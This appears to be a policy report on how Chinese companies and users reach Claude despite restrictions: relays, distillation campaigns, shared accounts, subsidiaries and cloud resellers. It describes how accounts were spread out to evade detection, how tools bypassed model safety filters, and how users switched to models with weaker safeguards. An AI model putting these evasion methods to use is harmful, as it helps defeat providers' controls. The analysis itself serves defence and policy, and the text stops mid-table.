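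Anthropic can make its bans more effective by banning linked accounts together instead of individually. It traced one account, which had passed on tens of thousands of messages within days, to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Its operator had logged in through the same intermediate servers as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Such links can expose accounts that would otherwise have lasted a month, which are the ones that keep a relay profitable. However, large customers can prepare for mass bans. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts used by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

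### China's response to relays

Relays also break Chinese rules, which require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian found that most small relays skip these steps without punishment, although the risk grows with the size of the business. Of the 17 services in *Real Money, Fake Models*, only one had a valid company registration in China, and 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. Four had closed by the time the paper was finished.

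On June 8, 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that some relays stored users' data without adequate encryption, which could allow others to steal or sell it (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry distinguished legitimate relays from unreliable ones and advised developers to use authorised platforms. Two weeks later, *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* (中新网, 2026), an article on the website of the state-run China News Service, described relays as facing a "storm" of rectification.

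In September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, questioned the seven AI companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation. According to 안, it then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Anthropic had accused of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. Some of those requests contained Chinese police and surveillance data. Until then, the authorities had largely tolerated Chinese AI companies' use of US models.

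Beijing's aims overlap only partly with Anthropic's. The Chinese authorities have focused on preventing sensitive data from leaving the country or reaching unauthorized people. A relay that encrypted its logs and kept government data out might satisfy them, but every request it handled would still break Anthropic's terms.

The June warnings did not end the market. Team Cymru recorded heavy traffic through relays in late August and had found more than 80,000 relays by late September. But it published no count from before June, so the warnings may still have reduced the market or slowed its growth.

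### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen Azure accounts

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. Its complaint alleged that they had stolen API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. It also alleged that they had written software that used the keys and bypassed the models' safety filters, then resold access to people who made harmful images with it.

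The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It described a network in which some people wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and others used them. Chinese relays divide their work in a similar way.

Microsoft's case was easier to bring than one against most relays would be. The customers whose keys were stolen were clear victims, and using a stolen key can be a crime under US computer fraud law wherever the user lives. An operator who divides up a subscription bought with a working card has broken a contract, and Anthropic would have to pursue the operator in China. The defendants also depended on one website that a US court could reach, while relays use hundreds of networks and a program that anybody can copy.

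A lawsuit could still help against relays that use stolen cards or keys, particularly those on rented servers in the United States, but would probably do less against the market as a whole. Anthropic was still finding stolen keys in relays in 2026, more than a year after Microsoft's seizure.

### Whether making access worse is enough

Qian argues that every control produces a trade in defeating it. Geoblocking created demand for relays, phone checks created demand for foreign numbers, and card requirements led to demand for foreign cards. ID checks now create demand for people willing to complete them for someone else. She compares this with China's own internet censorship, which created a market for software to get around it. The legal website Lawfare similarly treats distillation campaigns as an offshoot of a wider grey market that will be hard to dismantle.

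A defender of the controls could reply that no check keeps everyone out, and that the controls are meant to make prohibited access more expensive and less useful. Relay users get a worse service. They may receive a weakened or different model, they expose their code to strangers, and their access can stop without warning.

The evidence on price favours Qian. If the controls had made access expensive, people in China would pay more than permitted customers, but they pay much less. The low price is partly a result of how Anthropic sells Claude, and Anthropic could reduce the discount without checking anyone's identity. Ending free credits would remove one source of cheap accounts, though it would also inconvenience honest people who want to try the service.

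Qian's evidence about ID checks is weaker. She published her study about a month after Anthropic began asking some users for documents, and she reports that she could still use Claude from mainland China, through a connection in Singapore, without triggering the check. Because Anthropic did not ask her for ID, her experience doesn't show that people can easily get past the request. The one price she gives for a recruited identity comes from another market, where iris scans for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin sold for under $30.

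If a verified identity for Claude also cost $30, collecting $5 credits would be unprofitable. The shared subscription in the earlier example would still make $50 in a month if it survived. If Anthropic banned it halfway through without a refund, the relay would have spent $230 and collected $140, losing $90. It would lose $60 even without paying for the identity, so the early ban causes most of the loss. The ID check gives Anthropic about three more days to find the account before the relay recovers its costs.

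As with other checks, higher costs hinder bulk extraction much more than a single dangerous request. An attacker who needs only one session could easily afford ten times the current price. A relay also removes the main deterrent of an identity check for that attacker, because the account is in someone else's name.

The argument that controls need only raise costs also leaves out the harm to people who sell their identities. Qian points out that a face and passport collected to open a Claude account can later be used to open a fraudulent bank account, leaving the person who sold them to deal with the consequences. Wider ID checks would increase demand for these sellers, so any gain in keeping prohibited users out has to be weighed against that harm.

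No one has published a record of relay prices before and after each new control, which would help settle the argument. If the typical price had risen from 14 to 40 cents on the dollar after April 2026, for example, the ID checks would look worthwhile even with tens of thousands of relays still running. 안's October column gives a price of 10 percent of the list price, but that figure comes from Qian's May study, so it does not show that prices stayed low over the summer.

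## The distillation campaigns against US models

Chinese AI companies also use relays to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three of them generated more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, Google and the US government have also published findings, which makes these campaigns the best-documented case of prohibited companies getting access to AI models at scale.

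The prohibition came from Anthropic's terms of service. US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov explained in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026).

### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic published its findings on February 23, 2026, and divided the exchanges among the three companies as follows.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What it wanted from Claude | What connected the accounts to the company |
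|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, and grades for other answers | Request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Coding, data analysis and the use of software tools | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and the use of software tools | Request metadata, server details and the timing of its product plans |

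The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to their value. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from each attempt's score, so a reliable grader is useful even if it never writes example answers. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

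Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so it evidently still had plenty of working accounts.

The accounts came from relay networks that spread requests over Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million ÷ 24,000), which a programmer could reach through ordinary use of a coding tool that sends a new request at every step.

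### How linked accounts gave the campaigns away

In Anthropic's example of a prompt resembling those in the campaigns, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data and complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic found it suspicious that tens of thousands of variations came through hundreds of coordinated accounts and all targeted the same narrow ability.

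If one honest account in 1,000 sends a prompt like this in a given week, 10 million honest accounts will produce 10,000 matches, so a match alone is almost worthless as evidence. But suppose 200 accounts share a few payment cards, and 100 of them send the prompt. Among 200 unrelated honest customers, the expected number of matches would be 0.2, and the chance of five or more would be about two in a million.

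An honest company's wrapper could also produce this pattern by attaching the same instructions to every request. But the company would normally use its own account, and it has little reason to split the requests among hundreds of accounts made to look unrelated.

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic concluded that DeepSeek was spreading its requests across the accounts, which gets more work done and makes each account less conspicuous.

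Distillation campaigns spread their requests across many accounts to avoid detection, as money launderers do with cash. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so a launderer with $200,000 might send 25 people to deposit $8,000 each. No single deposit requires a report, but a bank that compares the accounts may notice that they all send the money to the same place. A model provider can't see where the answers are collected, so it has to link the accounts by how they are paid for, where they connect from and the prompts sent from them.

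Figures in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) show how little some of the later campaigns asked of each account.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 860 |
| Z.AI, collecting Claude's reasoning | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, replaying its users' conversations | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
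| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

A limit of 500 requests a day would have caught many of Alibaba's accounts, but probably few of Moonshot's or Xiaomi's. These estimates rest on averages, and some accounts may have handled other traffic. Still, a provider that examined accounts one at a time would have had little reason to suspect a customer who sent Claude six requests a day.

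### From a group of accounts to a named company

Anthropic needed more than links between accounts to identify who was behind them. It used network addresses, request metadata and details of the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people behave the same way on their own platforms. Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution.

The evidence varies in strength from case to case. Metadata that leads to particular researchers is hard to explain innocently. A match between the timing of requests and MiniMax's public product plans adds some support, but it is weaker evidence because many companies prepare coding products at about the same time. Anthropic has described this evidence but has not published the records, so outsiders have to rely largely on its judgement.

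Some of the relay accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider can correctly link a group of accounts to one relay and still be wrong about which company sent a particular request. If it bans the whole group, it also cuts off ordinary programmers using the same relay, who have broken Anthropic's terms too but were not distilling anything.

### What OpenAI and Google found

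OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on China on February 12, 2026, 11 days before Anthropic published its findings. It had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees "developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions", according to Seetharaman and Arámburo. The employees had used intermediaries that hid where requests came from and had written software to collect the answers automatically, according to passages quoted by Just Security.

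OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Taipei Times (2026) reported. The House committee concluded that year that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1, according to testimony by Mahmood (2026). A year later, OpenAI was still finding DeepSeek employees working on ways around its restrictions.

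Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's letter. Google had tracked more than 100,000 prompts meant to expose and copy the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English. Its systems countered them automatically, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

According to TechInformed, Google describes distillation as something an adversary does through "legitimate access". Someone can properly register and pay for an account and still use it to copy the model. An identity check would not flag such an account unless the provider had decided to exclude its owner.

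### The White House memo and the September advisory

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo on distillation (NSTM-4). He accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The government promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable.

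In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) considered these measures reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese AI companies. He compared them with earlier American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property, responses he considers ineffective, and argued that the government should have tightened its limits on chip exports. President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing may have discouraged this.

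On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a more detailed accusation in a joint advisory, AA26-251A, against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists the American models that each company has allegedly distilled since late 2024, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Two days later Anthropic accused seven companies, omitting StepFun and adding Xiaomi and SenseTime.

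The agencies believe the campaigns went ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

They recommend that AI companies take three immediate steps:

- Look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, and a personal subscription that handles as much work as a large business.
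- Subtly change the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
- Compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that connect customers to several models.

None of these is an identity check at sign-up. The first is like a bank comparing a customer's payments with what the customer told it to expect. The third addresses the problem, seen with Deutsche Bank's clients, that a customer excluded by one company can move to another that does not know why they were excluded.

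The second step could do more harm. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false alarm means an ordinary customer "being fed worse answers with no way to know". In the earlier example of a provider screening 10 million accounts, the first check flagged more than ten honest users for every prohibited one. A customer asked for a passport knows there is a problem and can respond, but one whose answers have quietly become worse can't appeal and may use a faulty answer in real work. The agencies suggest telling legitimate researchers about the changes, but providers would first have to know who those researchers are. Changing answers would be easier to justify after a provider has linked an account to a campaign than after one suspicious prompt.

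### The Chinese response

None of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. In June, Alibaba also did not answer questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times after Anthropic accused the company in a letter to US senators. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander" in April, and its spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's AI development.

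*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives a fuller defence from Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. Tian argues that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic would agree with the first point, since it calls distillation a legitimate method and objects to using it covertly on a competitor's model. SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused in September.

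Critics outside China have called Anthropic hypocritical because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work without asking, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral complaint, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns happened or how the companies got past its controls.

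### How much distillation contributed

The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop their models. Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

The number of exchanges indicates how much a company wanted the answers, but not how much they improved its models. The companies also used the exchanges for several purposes. Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. Z.AI used Claude to tidy up material it had already collected. Alibaba used it to help build its systems for developing models, so its total of more than 151 million exchanges from May to July is not a count of training examples.

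The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither could have helped train the original R1, which came out in January 2025, although they could have contributed to later DeepSeek models.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had presented the figure as the cost of the final training run, excluding earlier research, so it was never the full cost of developing the model. This does not show how much distillation saved.

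Evidence suggests that distillation has limits. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios acknowledged in his memo that distilled models do not reproduce the full abilities of the originals. Uren reports that DeepSeek's V4 was significantly delayed after the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips. DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months behind the best models. A company short of suitable chips can't close the whole gap by distilling Claude, because it still needs chips to train on Claude's answers.

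Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could bring significant gains in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the campaigns plausibly helped a good deal. Measuring their contribution would require training the same model with and without the distilled material. Alibaba or Moonshot could do this, but neither has published such a comparison. On the public evidence, it is reasonable to call the contribution "significant", but nobody outside the companies can show that it was "core".

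### What Anthropic caught, and how late

Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released its model, but after it had made more than 13 million exchanges. The agencies date the wider campaigns from late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic published its first figures. Anthropic may have banned some of the accounts much earlier, since its February disclosure does not give a start date for any of the three campaigns.

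In a letter dated June 10, 2026, Anthropic told senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5 (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). That is an average of 640,000 a day. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million.

Even if the later period included all 28.8 million exchanges from Anthropic's first count, it also included at least 122 million others. If Alibaba made all of those after June 5, it averaged about 2.2 million a day, below the peak of nearly 3 million. So the campaign may have more than tripled after Anthropic identified it. Alternatively, Anthropic's first count may have missed a large part of the traffic.

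In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it considered the routes that relays exploited most. The larger campaigns came afterwards. Alibaba's first group of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and household internet addresses. When Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly replaced them.

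Anthropic's counts for five companies between March and July total about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. The periods differ by company, and better detection probably explains some of the increase. Nobody knows how many campaigns Anthropic has missed, so a success rate can't be calculated from these figures.

Z.AI tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up because the model's safeguards interfered. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. This could mean that restricting access to approved customers works much better than checking accounts that anyone can open. But the Chinese companies may have found the public models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed an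 attempt.

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and act against those accounts together. It can also ask for identity documents when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Because monitoring triggers these identity checks, few of the fraudulent accounts would face one if Anthropic had not first noticed what they were doing.

### Answers cannot be frozen

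A bank can freeze a sanctioned customer's money, and a government can sometimes recover an equivalent sum after the money has moved, as US prosecutors did from Danske. Microsoft could deactivate prohibited customers' licence keys, though it could not take back software they had already used.

After Anthropic closes an account, the customer still has the model's answers, and copies can spread to companies that never had an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training material included conversations bought from data vendors. Banning every account SenseTime owned would not have removed any of that material, and a vendor can sell the same conversation to several companies.

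Once a company has trained a model on the answers, deleting the answers doesn't remove what the model learned. The company also can't recover every copy of the model if it has published it for anyone to download.

This makes delay more harmful for a model provider than for a bank. A bank may watch a suspicious account for a while to find out where the money goes, and may still recover some of it. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each extra day of watching let Alibaba collect nearly 3 million more answers from Anthropic. But banning accounts as soon as they look suspicious can alert the operator before the provider has found the rest of the accounts. Anthropic prefers to act against whole organisations, which makes sense only if it can identify them quickly.

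Another approach is to make stolen conversations less valuable for training. Claude now gives a summary of its internal reasoning instead of the full text. This works even when Anthropic is wrong about who a customer is, but it also prevents honest customers from seeing the full reasoning.

### Why volume monitoring misses a single request

Monitoring can limit a distillation campaign even when it starts late, because distillation requires a large number of answers. If Anthropic had stopped Alibaba halfway through its 151 million exchanges, Alibaba would have had about 75 million fewer. Later answers may be worth less than earlier ones, so this would not necessarily have halved the campaign's value to Alibaba, but even an imperfect control can help a provider.

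Repeated templates, unusual volume and coordinated timing across groups of accounts exposed these campaigns. A single request for a working cyberattack shows none of these patterns. If the person sending it uses a relay, they will still have the answer even if the relay is traced a week later.

The provider has to judge the request itself before the model answers. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards do this, and they hindered Z.AI regardless of who its employees claimed to be. A safeguard against dangerous content can therefore also reduce bulk extraction of that content. Counting requests does not protect against a single dangerous request, and catching a campaign of 151 million exchanges is very little evidence that Anthropic would catch such a request.

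## Overseas subsidiaries, cloud platforms and products built on a model

The distillation campaigns depended on false identities and pooled accounts, but Chinese companies have also reached Claude through real businesses that often trade under their own names. A subsidiary in Singapore can supply genuine incorporation papers and the passport of the employee applying for the account, so the provider will find nothing false by checking documents. To decide whether such a customer is prohibited, the provider has to find out who owns the business, where its staff work and whom it serves.

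The prohibition in these cases usually comes from the AI company's terms. Sanctions law applies only if a listed person owns or controls the business or somebody uses the model from an embargoed territory.

### Anthropic's ownership rule and OFAC's

Anthropic wrote its September 2025 ownership rule to address foreign subsidiaries. It argued that laws in countries such as China can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where the company operates or what its staff would prefer.

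Anthropic's rule bars companies "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported region, including any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule has only a percentage test, but OFAC's *Featured FAQs* and related guidance explain in more detail how to apply it.

| | OFAC's 50 Percent Rule | Anthropic's ownership rule |
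|---|---|---|
| Kind of prohibition | Sanctions law | Company terms |
| Owners who count | Blocked people and entities | Companies headquartered in unsupported regions |
| Threshold | 50 percent or more | More than 50 percent |
| Ownership through other companies | Counts if blocked persons own at least half of the company in between | Counts, but Anthropic gives no method |
| Several owners | OFAC adds their stakes together | Anthropic does not say |
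| Control without a majority | Does not trigger the rule | Barred if it comes from the ownership structure |

The two thresholds lead to different results for a joint venture that a Chinese company and an American company own equally. If the Chinese company is blocked, OFAC's rule blocks the joint venture too. Anthropic's percentage test does not cover it, because neither company owns more than half.

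OFAC applies its ownership test at each level of a corporate chain instead of multiplying the percentages. Suppose a blocked parent company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a firm in Singapore. The holding company is blocked because the parent owns at least half of it. The holding company's whole 60 percent stake then counts, so the Singapore firm is blocked too, even though the parent's economic share of it is only 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6).

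This method can block one company but not another in which a blocked owner has a larger economic share. If a blocked parent owned 49 percent of the holding company, and the holding company owned all of the Singapore firm, the parent's economic share would rise to 49 percent, but the rule would block neither company. *New 50 Percent Rule* quotes an example from OFAC in which a blocked person owns 50 percent of company A and 10 percent of company B, and A owns another 40 percent of B. OFAC adds the 10 and the 40 and treats B as blocked, although the person's economic share of B is 30 percent.

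Anthropic's percentage test covers the Singapore firm if the holding company is in China, because a company from an unsupported region then directly owns 60 percent of the firm. If only the parent is Chinese and the holding company is in a supported country, the parent's stake is 60 percent under OFAC's method but 36 percent if the two stakes are multiplied. Anthropic's announcement does not specify which method to use. The rule's wording about control probably covers the firm in this case too, because a parent with 60 percent of the votes at each level can usually choose who runs both companies.

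That wording helps less when two owners hold 30 percent each. If both are blocked, OFAC adds their stakes together, even when they are blocked under different sanctions programmes, and the firm is blocked because the total is 60 percent. Anthropic refers to ownership by "companies", and the plural may mean it would add the stakes of two Chinese shareholders. But Anthropic does not say so, and two unrelated shareholders who vote differently may not control the firm at all.

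Applying either rule requires ownership records that ordinary customer checks may not produce. US banks ask who owns at least 25 percent of a company, so their forms would reveal both 30 percent owners. The forms would miss three blocked owners with 20 percent each, even though OFAC would count their combined 60 percent.

### Control without a majority

A company does not fall under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule just because a blocked person owns 40 percent of it and makes all its decisions. OFAC has still punished firms that relied on the percentage alone, as Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes.

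In June 2025 OFAC announced a penalty of about $216 million against GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that had knowingly managed investments for Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian oligarch. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC replied that GVA's senior managers had dealt with Kerimov personally and knew he still had an interest in the investment. IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, settled a similar case for about $11.5 million that December. It had received written assurances that the investor was not acting for anyone under sanctions, but its executives knew the money was Kerimov's.

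OFAC's guidance of March 31, 2026 lists warning signs of this kind of arrangement, including transfers to relatives, transfers close to the date of the sanctions, and evasive answers about a blocked person's role. A model provider could likewise owe a penalty if its sales staff knew that a listed person was behind a customer, whatever the customer's share register showed.

Anthropic's wording about control covers more than OFAC's percentage test. For example, a founder in Beijing might own 20 percent of a Singapore company's shares but hold most of the votes. Anthropic would have good grounds to refuse the company, but it would have to read the company's constitution to find out how the votes are divided.

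Control can also come from a large loan or from a contract that lets another company run the business, and neither ownership rule clearly covers these cases. The rules also don't cover an independent firm that works for a prohibited client. For example, a software company owned entirely by Singaporeans could use Claude on a project for a company in Beijing without triggering either ownership rule.

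### Ant Group and ByteDance

The Financial Times reported on July 2, 2026, that large Chinese companies were still using Claude ten months after Anthropic introduced the ownership rule. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) summarises the findings. Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through connections that disguised their location. Other companies had used Claude through foreign subsidiaries' accounts on cloud platforms, including Microsoft's Azure.

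Five ByteDance employees said the company did not help them obtain Claude but had introduced the reimbursement scheme in 2026, according to now財經's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude*. The practices broke neither US nor Chinese law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, but they did breach Anthropic's terms.

The two companies' methods call for different checks. Ant's overseas arm, Ant International, is headquartered in Singapore and sells payment services under brands such as Alipay+ and WorldFirst, according to Caixin Global's *Ant Group has passed Hong Kong IPO waiting period* (2025). The summaries of the Financial Times report do not identify the Singapore entity that held the Claude accounts. If that entity was openly part of Ant, Anthropic could have found the connection by asking who owned it.

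Asking about company ownership would not have helped with ByteDance, because no company appeared on the accounts. Each subscriber was a real engineer who could have honestly passed a passport and selfie check. Anthropic could have caught them from signs that they were connecting from China, or perhaps from work that mentioned ByteDance's projects. Closing one of these accounts cuts off only one engineer, not the many employees who may share a corporate account.

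Qian wrote in May that the 2025 rule "closes the subsidiary loophole". The report on Ant suggests that Anthropic had closed it in its terms but not yet in practice. ByteDance was probably not unusual. A Chinese commentary translated in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* describes companies that ignored their employees' use of Claude or even paid for it. In April, Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* attributed Claude's success in China partly to big technology firms and start-ups that got around the restrictions. None of this shows how many employees used Claude or how much they used it.

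Anthropic responded that no other leading AI developer refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled businesses and their foreign subsidiaries, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). It added that it was working with its partners to find and ban accounts. If Anthropic is right about its competitors, a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that loses access to Claude can still openly buy an advanced model from another American developer.

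Anthropic had also increased its monitoring of signals such as the time zone on a user's computer. The time zone is a weak signal for companies that work through Singapore, because Singapore and China keep the same time.

Anthropic also ran a check inside Claude Code, its coding tool, which works on the user's computer. Users discovered hidden code that could flag people based in China or connected to a Chinese AI lab. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar described the code as an experiment from March against account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it.

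The discovery of code meant to detect prohibited users led Alibaba, one such user, to ban its employees from using Claude Code at work, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). The commentary in ChinAI calls the code a "backdoor", and permitted customers might also object to undisclosed checks in a tool that reads their source code. The ban is weak evidence that Alibaba stopped using Claude altogether, since Anthropic's count of the company's distillation traffic runs from May to July.

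### Who checks the customers of a cloud platform

Cloud platforms divide the work of selling and running a model in different ways. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers Claude on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the models. It also offers Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs the models and AWS handles sign-in, access permissions and billing, according to AWS.

Customers of both services start with an AWS account, so AWS collects their details first. On Bedrock, they then request access to Anthropic's models through AWS's website, and Anthropic's *I use Claude in Amazon Bedrock* directs their support questions to AWS. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of logs to investigate misuse. These logs help a company find an employee who misuses the model, but they do little if the company itself is the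 prohibited user.

Contracts extend a model developer's restrictions to customers who use the model through a cloud platform. Anthropic (2024) allowed customers to use Claude through Google's cloud only in countries that Anthropic itself supports. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule also affects customers of outside cloud providers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

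A cloud company therefore has to apply a stricter rule to one product than to the rest of its business. Microsoft can accept a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary as an Azure customer for storage and computing, and may know exactly who owns it. To keep the subsidiary from using Claude, Microsoft would have to use that knowledge again when the subsidiary requests the model. Microsoft had trouble with a similar task when it sold software in Russia, because its screening did not combine customer information from its different databases.

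In *Amazon Bedrock models access revoked all of a sudden*, a user in Serbia complained in 2024 of losing access through AWS to Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models, while Amazon's own models remained available. AWS support blamed a Russian tax address. The user replied that the address had always been Serbian and that the bills were paid with a Serbian bank card. This is one person's account, but it suggests that AWS offered its own models in some places where it did not offer Claude, and that it used tax records to determine customers' locations. If the user's account is accurate, AWS had the wrong address on record, and Anthropic had no direct relationship with the customer through which to correct it.

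The word "region" also causes confusion because Anthropic and AWS use it differently. Anthropic's supported regions concern where customers are. An AWS Region is a group of data centres, and the choice of Region determines where AWS processes a request, as AWS's *Regional availability by models* explains. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has no Europe-only option on Bedrock, so AWS cannot promise to keep a Fable request within Europe, but European customers are not excluded. A request that AWS processes in Tokyo could come from a customer whose parent company is in Beijing.

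### One wrapper's terms

Knack, which sells tools for building business software without writing code, offers an AI Builder that is subject to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. A small company might use it to make a booking system by describing the system it wants. As with any wrapper, the model's developer cannot tell from the connection whether that company is in Canada or China.

Anthropic's regional restrictions apply to that company through two contracts. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, a business customer "and its Users" must follow several policies when using the service, including the one on supported countries. Knack in turn lists the same policy among the terms for its AI Builder, which it updated in May 2026. Carahsoft, an authorised reseller, copies Anthropic's clause almost word for word into its own contract.

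The clause makes Knack responsible for where its users are but does not prescribe a method for checking their locations. Knack could compare billing addresses, phone numbers and network addresses, or rely on its customers to read the terms. Its list of policies does not describe any check.

Anthropic has built a way for wrappers and resellers to pass on more information. With the feature that Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes, a business can register each of its customers and attach that customer's reference number to every request. According to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*, a profile can contain:

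- the customer's name and country, and what type of entity it is
- when it opened its account with the wrapper or reseller, and whether the account is still active
- coded versions of its name and email address, known as hashes
- whether it is an end user of a product or a company buying resold access to Claude

This resembles the sender's details in a bank payment message. If 50 of Knack's customers sent suspicious requests, Anthropic could use their reference numbers to ask about those 50 instead of cutting off Knack. Hashes might also let Anthropic recognize the same customer at two wrappers without learning the customer's email address. A wrapper can also send a customer a link to Anthropic's verification portal, where Anthropic can check the customer directly.

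Anthropic does not verify the details, so they are otherwise only as reliable as the business that supplies them. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* required a reseller to name each company to which it resold access, but a later version lets the reseller leave the name blank. A reseller that wants to hide a Chinese-owned client could leave the profile empty or enter a permitted country.

### Careless wrappers and deliberate relays

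A wrapper that doesn't check its users' locations can let in as many prohibited people as a relay of the same size. Both send many people's requests from one server, so their traffic may look similar. They differ in how they get access to the model and in how the provider can respond.

| | Wrapper that fails to check | Relay |
|---|---|---|
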